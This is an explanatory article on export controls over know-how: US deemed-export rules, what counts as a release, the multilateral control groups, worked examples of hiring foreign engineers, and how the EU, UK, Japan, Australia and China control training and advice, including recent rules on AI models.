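# Export controls on know-how: intangible technology transfer, deemed exports and published research

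## What export law controls when nothing is shipped

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to another country. States use them chiefly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from rivals and armed groups. Knowledge is the least familiar of the three, because a person can export it without shipping anything.

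Suppose an engineer at a company in the United States designs shielding that protects aircraft electronics from electromagnetic pulses, using a method the company keeps secret. A visiting colleague from a foreign partner firm asks how it works. The engineer draws the layout on a whiteboard, answers questions for half an hour and lets the visitor watch a test. The visitor takes home no drawings or files, but under US law the engineer has still made an export to the visitor's home country, because the rules treat such a disclosure as a "deemed export". That export may or may not have needed a licence. In Britain the same conversation would not need one, whatever the visitor's nationality, unless the technology was for weapons of mass destruction abroad, according to the UK government's *Export of technology*.

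### What counts as technology

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. An individual is a "foreign person" if they are not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology, or when someone exchanges technology with them in speech or writing. So explaining a technology to a foreign person at a whiteboard, or letting them watch a test that reveals it, could count as an export.

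Most shop talk needs no licence because its subject is not on a control list, a government's official inventory of what may need one. The list BIS keeps, the Commerce Control List, consists mostly of dual-use items, which Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, defined as things created mainly for civilian purposes that can also improve military equipment. It has ten categories, each with five lettered groups, including D for software and E for technology. Technology entries normally cover the know-how for developing, producing or using a listed object. The engineer's know-how, however, has its own entry, 7E102, in category 7, navigation and avionics. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give it as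 an example of know-how listed in its own right.

BIS's *Part 772* defines "technology" broadly, as information in any form that is necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item, including what a person learns by looking. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common control lists, divides technology into two kinds in its *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006): technical data (blueprints, formulae, manuals and the like) and technical assistance (instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting). Programs themselves fall under a separate heading, software.

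The US regulates arms separately under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. ITAR restricts certain information, called "technical data", and also assistance. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, warns its staff that teaching a foreign national to design a defence article is an export, even if the teaching is only spoken.

The Wassenaar states control only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion that gets the item to the performance for which it is listed. If a machine tool is listed for its accuracy, know-how for achieving that accuracy needs a licence, but know-how for painting the casing does not. Deciding which know-how counts as required is hard, but Bromley and Maletta fairly point out that it is equally hard for a paper manual and an e-mail. Some of the difficulty people blame on intangible transfers therefore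 comes from controlling technology in any form.

### How know-how crosses a border

A customs officer can open a suitcase and find a printed manual, but the same manual sent as an e-mail attachment does not pass through customs. Bromley and Maletta write that in 2000 most companies, even those with a global presence, found it hard to communicate electronically across borders, but by 2003 licensing authorities saw a significant rise in the volume of controlled data moving this way. E-mails leave copies, so investigators can sometimes reconstruct a transfer afterwards. Companies, however, may have to keep a record each time they put controlled technology in a message or on a server.

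Cloud storage further weakens the link between technology and a border, because providers move files among servers in several countries and users may never learn where a file was stored. BIS has responded with rules for encrypted files that depend more on who can read them than on where they are. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But a person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the technology without permission, needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself.

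Anyone who has a program's source code, the version that people write and can read, can study its method, change it, run it and copy it without loss. Often nobody sends the code, because a developer abroad can download it from a shared repository, and to an outsider the traffic looks like any other. The EU's 2009 regulation on dual-use goods covered this by defining exports to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. The US deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs and from which a reader learns much less.

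Conversations and inspections leave the fewest records. The University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers about briefings, telephone calls, laboratory visits and design reviews, which may be recorded only as calendar entries. Bromley and Maletta report that Dutch officials consider a telephone description controlled only if it is detailed enough for the listener to reproduce the information. That seems sensible, though only someone on the call could apply the test. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* advises that access to equipment does not necessarily release technology, but instruction in operating or repairing it may.

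Training and hands-on help take the longest and transfer knowledge that documents leave out. Much of this is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing a task or by working beside someone who can. It crosses borders when people travel, so Bromley and Maletta think export controls need to be supplemented by other tools, such as visa policy. They also noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether anyone had yet passed on controlled know-how of this kind by video call.

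The 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 CFR § 734.2*) defined the release of technology to include "the application to situations abroad of personal knowledge" acquired in the United States. The current definition, which dates from 2016, has no such clause. Telling a foreigner abroad about controlled technology is still a release, but using one's own experience there no longer automatically counts as one.

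### How a licence requirement arises

Not every export under the EAR needs a licence. Under BIS's *Part 732*, whether one is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The engineer, or more likely the company's compliance officer, would first ask whether the rules cover the information at all. They do not cover published information, published patents, the content of university catalogue courses, or the results of fundamental research (research whose results scientists ordinarily publish). A company's private shielding method does not fall into any of these categories.

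The next step is to classify the information. The exporter may do this alone or ask BIS, which must answer, and a wrong classification does not excuse exporting without a required licence. Information that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99. The shielding method does match an entry, and each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. BIS publishes a chart that sets countries against those reasons, and an X where the two meet means the export needs a licence. For a deemed export, the country is that of the visitor's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so the same half-hour at the whiteboard may need a licence for one visitor but not another.

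The officer then checks the recipient against the government's lists of barred parties and asks about the end use. Finally, the officer checks whether a licence exception applies, which is a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions. If none does, the company applies to BIS for a licence and waits for a decision before having the conversation.

That wait is more awkward for conversations than for goods. A company can classify a machine once and ship it unchanged a hundred times. It has to classify a conversation before it happens, and the visitor may ask a follow-up question that the classification doesn't cover.

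### Catch-all controls

A weapons programme can use ordinary things that are on no control list. Someone might, for example, teach routine fermentation practice to a person who means to grow a pathogen. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence for unlisted items when the end use is dangerous enough.

The US version for biological weapons has the two usual triggers, which BXA (now BIS) set out in *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technical Data* (2002). An exporter needs a licence for any item under the EAR that it knows will go into a biological weapon in certain countries. Officials can also inform an exporter that a sale or disclosure anywhere in the world needs a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. When they do this by writing to a single company, people in the trade call it an "is-informed" letter.

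Another US prohibition forbids US persons to support weapons proliferation without authorisation. BIS applies it even where the technology is public and therefore outside the EAR, so a US person can need a licence to explain a library book to someone building such a weapon.

Catch-all controls on know-how are weakest where they depend on what the speaker knows. The first trigger does not cover an engineer who has no reason to suspect the visitor, and the second works only if officials learn of the contact beforehand. Catch-alls give prosecutors and cautious companies grounds to act, but they seem less likely to stop a transfer that neither party mentions to anyone.

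### Who agrees the lists

Much of the Commerce Control List comes from four supplier groups, in which exporting states agree on common lists and guidelines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, formally established in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. All four also have catch-all controls. Wassenaar's applies only to military uses in countries under an arms embargo, whereas those of the other three apply to every destination.

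The groups have no power over companies. Each participating government carries out the nuclear guidelines through its own laws, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, from DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security agency, describes the same arrangement for the other groups. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, of April 2004, is wider because it requires every state, inside the groups or not, to control materials and technology for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It followed the discovery of the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan trafficked in nuclear technology. Like the groups' guidelines, the resolution applies to governments, and exporters answer to national law. In a country whose law does not cover conversation, an engineer does not break export law by talking.

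The groups were slow to address intangible transfers. Their predecessor, the Cold War committee CoCom, asked members in the 1970s to control technical data and assistance only "insofar as national legislation allowed", and Wassenaar began with much the same reservation. In December 2000 its members were still studying how, and how much, to control such transfers, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. A year later, Bromley and Maletta note, they agreed that each state's law should let it control listed software and know-how however they are transferred.

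The Australia Group went further in June 2002, when it announced that it would control "for the first time" the intangible transfer of knowledge usable for chemical and biological weapons. A US government fact sheet (USINFO, 2004) lists the means of transfer as fax, telephone, e-mail and speech. The United States had proposed the control, according to BIS's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*, and at the same meeting the group became the first to adopt a catch-all. The Missile Technology Control Regime was preparing guidelines on intangible transfers by the mid-2000s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed a paper of good practices on them as late as July 2025, at a meeting in Cape Town, according to its *Good Practices*.

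Wassenaar's 2006 best-practice text sets out what states think they can do about transfers that no customs officer sees. Members agreed to support laws that define what an intangible export is and when it occurs, and that exempt public information and basic science. They also agreed to identify the companies, universities and individuals who hold controlled technology and encourage them to police themselves by setting up compliance programmes and appointing export control officers. For enforcement, they supported record-keeping, regular checks, training for investigators, surveillance of suspects and penalties.

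Nearly all of this happens away from the border, and much of it after the transfer. The record-keeping item also has an obvious gap. It requires records only of transfers "for which licenses have been issued", so it misses the ones that worry governments most, those for which nobody applied for a license.

US law also tries to control know-how after it has gone abroad. BIS treats some encryption and engine technology as American no matter how foreigners have "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. Other foreign technology that draws on US know-how falls outside this control if the controlled US share is small, at most 25 per cent of its value for most destinations, though it is not obvious how to measure the American share of an idea. All these rules require a transfer between a giver and a receiver, each tied to a country. It is an open question whether such rules can govern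 a capability that people copy or use remotely without a shipment. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government treated foreign nationals' access to two AI models as an export.

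## How the US deemed-export rule works

The June 2026 order drew on a rule that the US Commerce Department added to the EAR in the mid-1990s. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind the regulations at the time, already covered transfers inside the country, but only where the giver knew or intended that the technology would go on to someone unauthorised. The new rule dropped that condition, so a release to a foreign engineer counts as an export even if the engineer never goes home or tells anyone. BIS reasons in its *"Deemed Export" FAQs* that people have no more effective way of disclosing design know-how than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

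The 1979 Act later lapsed, and presidents kept the EAR in force under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the June 2026 order, says only that Congress "appeared to ratify" the deemed-export rule by acquiescence. The rule seems to have a firmer legal basis than that, because ECRA itself defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers can still argue about what counts as a release, which the Act does not define.

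### What counts as a release

The deemed-export rule is in section 734.13 of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Section 734.14 covers releases abroad to people from third countries, which are "deemed reexports". If a German firm holds controlled US technology and explains it to an Indian engineer in its Munich office, that counts as a reexport to India, and the firm may need a US licence.

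Of the two kinds of release in section 734.15, exchanges are fairly easy to recognise, but inspections are harder because people see much more than they learn. The older text counted any visual inspection of US-origin equipment and facilities by a foreign national, so on a literal reading a walk through a factory was an export. BIS changed this in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), explaining that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the know-how to make it. BIS had also planned to describe technology as including information "gleaned" through inspection. A commenter objected that what visitors glean depends on how capable they are, which nobody can measure, and BIS changed the word to "revealed". The new word is better, but the difficulty remains, because a process engineer may learn much more than a sales manager from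 a glance at the same open machine.

BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, since access of that kind reveals nothing. So if a foreign employee's login would open a folder of controlled designs, no export takes place until the employee opens it. (The company would still want access logs, in case it ever has to show that nobody did.)

These statements appear in the explanation BIS published with the rule, not in the rule itself. Three commenters asked for wording to make clear that inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology, or that only actual access counts. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. It did codify that the ability to access properly encrypted files is not a release. Anyone relying on the broader point that only actual access counts is relying on BIS's interpretation of its own rule. This now matters a good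 deal because the June 2026 order concerned people who could use a model without seeing inside it.

When someone opens the folder, whoever caused the release is responsible. A person who uses a password or breaks in to obtain technology needs whatever authorisation an exporter would have needed, whether or not they know the technology is controlled. BIS wrote that a company that merely stored the files did not cause the release. The company would be liable if it conspired with the intruder or stored the files knowing that the intruder would take them without a licence.

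Section 734.20 gives foreign companies some relief. A firm abroad that already has authority to hold the technology can share it with permanent employees who are nationals "exclusively" of close US allies, as long as the sharing takes place in an allied country or the United States. For other permanent employees, the firm can either rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel there or a salary from there. If it chooses screening, it must also have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and keep the records for at least five years. Employers in the United States have no equivalent route for their own staff. They still need a licence if one is required for the engineer's country, though careful screening is a reason for BIS to grant it.

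### Source code and compiled programs

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which fits the idea that a release has to reveal something. But programmers can reconstruct source code from a compiled program, a process the Harvard Law Review essay describes as challenging and inefficient. The exclusion applies no matter how hard that work is, so the rule protects less know-how as reverse engineering becomes easier.

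The exclusion applies only within the United States, so sending or carrying a compiled program out of the country is an ordinary export that may need a licence. Since December 2024 BIS has applied the same controls to the licence keys that let a customer run the software.

The rule treats hardware much like compiled code. The University of Pittsburgh tells researchers in *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* that a foreign person in the United States may operate an item controlled under the EAR without an export licence. Encryption has separate rules. Handing over encryption source code inside the United States is an export only if the recipient is a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. BIS says foreign nationals in the United States may use such code freely, although an American who gives them technical help with it may need authorisation.

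### The part of the know-how that counts

Most of a company's documents about a listed product may need no licence, because controls generally cover only "required" technology, as the Wassenaar states agreed. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes this as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the controlled performance. In its example, a list entry controls a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production techniques A, B and C together can reach no more than 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product to 400 MHz or beyond. Only D and E are required technology, so a manufacturer can teach A, B and C to a foreign engineer without a licence under that entry, even though it uses them in every controlled unit it makes.

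The same reasoning applies when a company adapts a civil product. BIS gives the example of a civil aircraft switch that its maker modifies for use in military aircraft. The know-how common to both switches stays under the light civil control, and only the additional know-how for the military version comes under the military entry.

Two things limit how far this narrows the rule. First, required technology stays controlled even when the maker also uses it in a less capable product, so using technique D in a 300 MHz model does not release it from control. Second, some entries set no numerical threshold. The list covers certain military aircraft simply because they are for military use, and BIS treats any know-how peculiar to making an aircraft military as required, "regardless of significance".

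In 2015 BIS proposed a definition of the vague phrase "peculiarly responsible". Information would have qualified if a company used it to develop, make or service a controlled item, unless one of several exceptions applied. Twelve commenters objected that the proposal was confusing and would greatly expand the controls. BIS agreed and dropped it, so companies still have to decide, mostly by engineering judgement, which steps in a process count as "peculiarly responsible".

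"Use" also has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Where an entry controls technology for "use", the information has to cover all six. A manual that teaches a foreign technician only to run and repair a machine would not be controlled as "use" technology. But some entries list the activities separately, and information on any one of them is then enough.

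### Which country the export goes to

For someone with ties to several countries, the destination of a deemed export depends on which agency is asking.

Commerce treats technology released to a foreign person as going to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS followed this practice for years before codifying it in 2016. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, records the EAR's wording at the time, "home country or countries". BIS's FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Technology released to this person counts as going to the United Kingdom, whether the release happens there, in Germany or in the United States. The same is true for an Indian citizen who acquires British citizenship and keeps their Indian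 citizenship.

The test uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. As written, it treats a British citizen who later becomes a permanent resident of China as Chinese. BIS weighs family, professional, financial and employment ties only when a person's status is uncertain. Some commenters on the 2016 rule complained that employers find it hard to tell what permanent residency means under another country's law. BIS thought the point had merit but deferred it.

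The State Department's test for arms is much wider than the Commerce Department's. Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets out both tests for its researchers. Under the ITAR, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Former citizenships count, so releasing data to an engineer who left Iran as a child and has been a Canadian citizen for thirty years may still count as an export to Iran. *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the State Department has proposed to stop counting former citizenships, on the ground that a former status should not automatically result in an export to that country. The text in force in May 2025 still counted them.

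University guidance does not always match the regulations. The University of Pittsburgh tells its staff that the State Department considers country of birth and all current citizenships, but the ITAR text refers to citizenship held, not birth. The University of Minnesota's *Exports to Non-US Persons in the US* gives "country of origin" as the test under both sets of rules, which would be wrong for many naturalised citizens of third countries. An employer who followed it could apply for unnecessary licences.

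The EAR leave technology related to producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, to the Energy Department, which regulates it under Part 810 of its rules. Part 810 covers assistance to nuclear programmes abroad and the sharing of nuclear technology with foreign nationals in the United States. The Energy Department publishes a list of countries that it has generally authorised, and sharing with a national of any other country usually needs a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. This list serves the same purpose as the reasons for control and the country chart under the EAR. Commerce's rule about the most recent citizenship may not apply under Part 810, so an employer would do well to ask the Energy Department about anyone who holds more than one.

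### Defence services

The EAR control goods, software and technology but, with a few exceptions, not services. The best-known exception is the ban on supporting weapons proliferation. Otherwise, an American engineer who helps a foreign customer needs a Commerce licence only if the help involves exporting something controlled, such as know-how.

The ITAR control defence services as well as defence articles. The Arms Export Control Act provides for the President to designate both, and the President has delegated this to the Secretary of State, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). A defence service is, broadly, assistance or training for foreign persons in designing, making, repairing or using a defence article. Providing one is an export wherever it happens, and it requires approval even if the American uses only public information. For example, an American may send a foreign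 army a tank manual that anyone can download, but needs the State Department's approval to visit the army's workshop and show its mechanics how to follow the manual.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of tacit knowledge, because the mechanics could already read the manual but lacked someone who knew how to do the job. However, it makes it hard to say where ordinary teaching ends. BIS has pointed out that the ITAR control a service only if it is "directly related" to a defence article, but in 2016 the two agencies were still trying to agree on what the phrase meant.

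The ITAR are also stricter about encrypted files. Under their *Release* provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, using a password to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release even if no foreign person sees the result.

### What employers have to do

Many companies first encounter the deemed-export rule when they hire from abroad. Since 2011, an employer petitioning for certain work visas, including the H-1B for specialist workers, has had to certify on the immigration form that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR, and state whether it needs a licence to release technology to the worker. If it does, it must keep the technology from the worker until it has the licence.

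BIS does not regulate hiring, and a company doesn't need a licence for every foreign employee. Its FAQs describe a firm with two divisions that handle controlled data on advanced materials. The firm would probably need licences for the foreign engineers in those divisions but not for administrative staff elsewhere. BIS still advises the firm to read all the job descriptions, because a technical manager or trainer in another department may need the same data.

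A deemed-export license application largely concerns one person. According to BIS's guidelines, published under the heading *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the employer sends a letter explaining exactly what the worker will do with the technology. The employer also sends the worker's résumé, which covers education, jobs and military service and explains any gaps. BIS suggests entering a nominal one dollar per person as the value of the export.

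The employer should also describe its technology control plan, which sets out how it will keep foreign nationals from seeing technology they aren't authorized to access. A plan might cover badge access to certain rooms, restricted network folders, a list of who may attend which meetings, and training for the worker's colleagues. The colleagues probably matter most, because restricting a folder does little good if one of them answers questions about its contents.

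BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if its policy for the worker's home country allows the release, the risk of diversion is acceptable, and the employer accepts the licence conditions. The standard conditions restrict the worker to the minimum technology the job needs and limit the licence to two years. The worker must certify in writing that they will not pass the technology on without first getting any authorisation the EAR require, and the employer must keep a record of changes in the worker's visa status.

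BIS also publishes standard conditions for chip technology. They bar access to know-how for designing or making lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and to data on chips more advanced than the 65-nanometre generation. They also bar access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for "neural". The industry passed 65 nanometres long ago, so the conditions are more useful as an example of how BIS sets limits than as a guide to where it would set them now.

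### Hiring one engineer

Suppose a US chip designer hires an engineer from China who has since become a Canadian citizen and will work in California on a visa. The engineer is a foreign person, so the deemed-export rule applies. The EAR treats any release of technology to the engineer as an export to Canada, the country of their most recent citizenship, and most listed technology can go to Canada without a licence. If the engineer were still a Chinese citizen and had not later gained citizenship or permanent residence elsewhere, the company would need a licence to share much of its advanced know-how with them.

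The company should also ask who else employs the engineer. If the engineer is on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements, BIS treats a release to the engineer as a release to that organisation. The company may then need a licence even for unlisted technology. This does not apply if the engineer only used to work there.

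On the first day the engineer asks for a manual that an instrument maker has posted on its public website. The manual is published, so the EAR do not control it, and a Chinese citizen could read it too. If the maker gave the manual only to customers who promised to keep it confidential, the company would have to classify it.

Next the engineer needs a process recipe, a secret set of temperatures, gases and timings for one step in making a chip. BIS considers a holder's reluctance to share information with competitors a fairly reliable sign that the EAR cover it, and no chip company would share a recipe with a competitor. The company then has to work out whether the recipe is what takes the chip past a threshold on the control list. If so, the recipe is required technology and would probably come under entry 3E001, for chip-making know-how. A Canadian citizen would still usually need no licence,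 but a Chinese citizen generally would. There are exceptions, because BIS left deemed exports out of some of the chip controls it introduced in October 2022. Under the standard conditions, a licence would cover only as much process know-how as a designer needs to work with the process engineers. If the recipe contributes nothing to the listed performance, it is not required technology and may need no licence for either person.

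The company also has its own design software. Letting the engineer read the source code is a release, so the company has to classify the software and check whether it needs a license for Canada. Letting the engineer run the compiled version is not a deemed export, regardless of citizenship. But if the engineer takes a laptop with the program on it to a conference in Shanghai, the company is making an ordinary export to China, even though the engineer is Canadian.

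The answers would change again if the company won a contract for a missile-guidance chip and the design came under the ITAR. Showing the engineer the technical data would then be an export to Canada and, if the engineer ever held Chinese citizenship, to China as well. The State Department refuses arms exports to China as a matter of policy. The engineer could continue working with the commercial recipe, but the company would have to keep the engineer away from the missile work.

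## How other countries control advice, training and visiting researchers

If the Chinese-born Canadian engineer took the same job in Munich, European export law would give the employer no general reason to ask about citizenship. Governments mostly agree on which technologies to list but disagree about when a lesson or conversation counts as an export. In the European Union, the knowledge normally has to cross a border. Australia, like the United States, considers the listener's nationality. Japan considers where the listener lives and who has influence over them. Britain controls conversations within the country only when they serve a weapons programme. China uses several of these tests and adds one of its own, the speaker's nationality.

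### The European Union

Regulation 2021/821, which replaced the EU's 2009 regulation in September 2021, defines an export to include sending software or technology by telephone, e-mail or other electronic means to a destination outside the EU's customs territory. This includes describing technology over a "voice transmission medium", so an engineer in Munich who explains a controlled design to a customer in São Paulo by telephone needs an authorisation. Under the older regulation, the Dutch government likewise treated sending a bird-flu manuscript abroad as an export, and required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get a licence first.

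Explaining the design to a Brazilian colleague in the Munich office is not an export, because nothing leaves the customs territory. It makes no difference whether the colleague is an employee, a doctoral student or a guest. This has an odd result: a visitor can ask anything on Friday, but the firm may need an authorisation to answer a follow-up question by telephone on Monday, when the visitor is back home. (If the design contains controlled American technology, the US rule on releases abroad still applies.)

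The regulation has a separate rule for "technical assistance", such as training and advice. This rule does apply inside the EU, because it covers help given to a resident of another country who is "temporarily present" there. It rarely requires a licence, because the help must relate to a listed item and the authorities must have told the provider that the item is or may be intended for a weapon of mass destruction, or for certain military uses, chiefly in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether a licence is needed. Public information and basic scientific research are exempt, as is help to residents of close partners such as Japan and the United States. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items or to providers who only suspect a dangerous use.

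The EU rule depends on where a person lives, not their nationality. A researcher from Brazil with a three-year contract at a Dutch university lives in the EU, so even the rule on temporary visitors does not apply to them. Unless sanctions against a particular country are stricter, the university can teach the researcher listed technology, and the regulation does not require a licence when the researcher moves home and uses what they learned. The rule is easy to follow because an employer only needs to know where people are, but it leaves the most effective means of transfer, the movement of trained people, almost uncontrolled.

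### The United Kingdom

Great Britain kept the EU's 2009 regulation when it left the EU, while Northern Ireland follows the 2021 one. Britain controls the sharing of technology in conversations within the country only if the speaker knows that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad, or the government has told them that it may be. University supervisors rarely know that much about a listener's plans.

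Britain also checks some people before they arrive. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign Office has run since 2007, requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get a certificate before they apply for a visa. It first covered knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. The government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to researchers as well as students in 2021. Nationals of the EU and a few other countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, are exempt. Applicants describe their proposed research and give details of their education, publications and funding. A certificate covers one course or project, so someone who changes topic may need another.

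Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to more than a thousand in 2022, according to Foreign Office figures that the Guardian obtained. The figures do not show how many of the people refused would have passed on anything dangerous.

ATAS suits tacit knowledge better than a licence for each disclosure, because officials decide once whether a person should join a laboratory and the supervisor need not classify every conversation afterwards. But it is blunter than the US rule, which leaves a foreign student free to take part in fundamental research. ATAS can keep the same student out of a project whose results will all be published. Once the student has a certificate, the scheme does little to control what they learn.

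### Japan

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to send listed technology abroad or to provide it to a "non-resident" inside Japan. A foreigner who works at an office in Japan, or who has lived there for six months, becomes a resident. For years, a foreign student could therefore spend six months at a Japanese laboratory, become a resident, and then learn listed technology without anyone needing permission, even if a foreign government was paying the student throughout.

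The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry addressed this with a clarification that took effect in May 2022. It treats a resident as a foreign recipient if they are under strong foreign influence, in any of three situations:

- They have an employment or similar contract with a foreign government or organisation and are under its direction.
- They receive, or have a promise of, substantial money or other benefits from a foreign government, with a quarter of annual income as the guideline.
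- They are acting in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The test also applies to Japanese citizens. A Japanese professor with a second post at a foreign university could count as a foreign recipient, unless the two employers have agreed that the Japanese university's instructions take priority. A Brazilian student with no such ties would no longer count after six months in Japan.

A test based on foreign influence is closer to what governments worry about than one based on nationality. A naturalised citizen may take a foreign government's money, and most foreign students have no dealings with any government's weapons programme. But influence is harder to see than nationality. The ministry does not expect universities to investigate their staff, so they mostly rely on a signed declaration at hiring and a duty to report later changes. The declaration helps with people who would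 otherwise forget to disclose a tie, and it gives the university a defence, but someone who has agreed to work secretly for a foreign government would presumably sign it too.

### Australia

Australian export law used to cover technology that people sent abroad but not what they told a foreigner in Australia. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 changed this. It took effect on 1 September 2024, and its three new offences became enforceable on 1 March 2025. The first covers supplying listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, much like the US deemed-export rule. The second covers passing on certain Australian goods and technology after they have gone abroad, and the third covers services, such as training, that relate to military items. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

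Parliament passed the Act largely because of AUKUS, Australia's security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The US government wanted Australia to have comparable controls before allowing most defence technology to go there without a licence. The Act in turn exempts supplies to British and American citizens and permanent residents, and to nationals of 25 other countries, including Japan, New Zealand and most of western Europe. An Australian laboratory therefore needs no permit to teach listed technology to a German postdoctoral researcher, but it may need one to teach a Brazilian.

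After universities objected that the bill would hinder ordinary collaboration, the government added an exemption for fundamental research. It applies only if nobody has restricted disclosure of the results for defence or security reasons. Together, the exemptions probably remove most university teaching and research from the offence. The offence still covers mainly unpublished industrial and military know-how, and it most affects nationals of countries outside the list.

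### China

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. Article 2 applies when controlled items, including technology and services, are moved out of the country, and when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreign citizens or organisations (China Daily, *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020). The law firm Pillsbury (2020) compared the rule on provision to the US deemed export rule and warned that it could affect exchanges between Chinese and foreign employees of the same company.

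This rule is wider than the American one because it can still apply when the speaker is abroad. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law* advises companies that the law covers transfers by Chinese citizens anywhere in the world. On a literal reading, a Chinese engineer in California who explains a listed process to an American colleague needs a Chinese licence, even if American rules do not restrict the conversation. Beijing seems unlikely to learn of such a conversation. Once the engineer has settled in Canada and become a citizen there, Chinese law no longer treats them as Chinese, although the US arms rules still do.

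More detailed rules followed in December 2024, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated them into English as *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). The regulation names donation, exhibition, cooperation and assistance as ways of exporting a dual-use item. The Ministry of Commerce normally has 45 working days to decide on a licence, so a conversation that needs one could be delayed for weeks. Transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong also count as exports.

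China also has an older system, a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm guide for AI companies, describes this system as parallel to the Export Control Law and only partly overlapping with it. The catalogue protects commercial and cultural secrets as well as military ones. The 2025 version, in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of methods for making traditional xuan paper and restricts a technique for restoring ancient paintings. It also restricts technology for "personalized information push" services, meaning recommendation algorithms that learn a user's preferences and select content to match. China added this entry in August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business,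 and it gave the Chinese government a say in whether the algorithm could be part of a sale.

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data. The additions went out for public comment, but an interim measure already requires exporters of these technologies to register before exporting. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a commerce ministry spokesman as saying that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as a technology export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface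 would not. A company installing a model on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The US government had taken nearly the opposite position in its June order.

The spokesman's test was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. So China has one system that mainly covers transfers across the border and another that also depends on who is sharing the technology with whom.

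#### Know-how about rare earths

China's broadest attempt to control teaching came on 9 October 2025, when the Ministry of Commerce issued Announcement 62 on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products. China dominates the processing of these metals, and the announcement covers know-how for mining, separating and recycling them, for making magnets, and for assembling and repairing the production lines. The text, in ReConnect China's *商务部公告2025第62号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), defines an export to include giving the know-how to a foreigner inside or outside China by any means, such as teaching, joint research, consulting or employment. Everyone in China counts as an exporter, including foreigners, and applicants who want to teach a foreigner inside the country must submit a special form.

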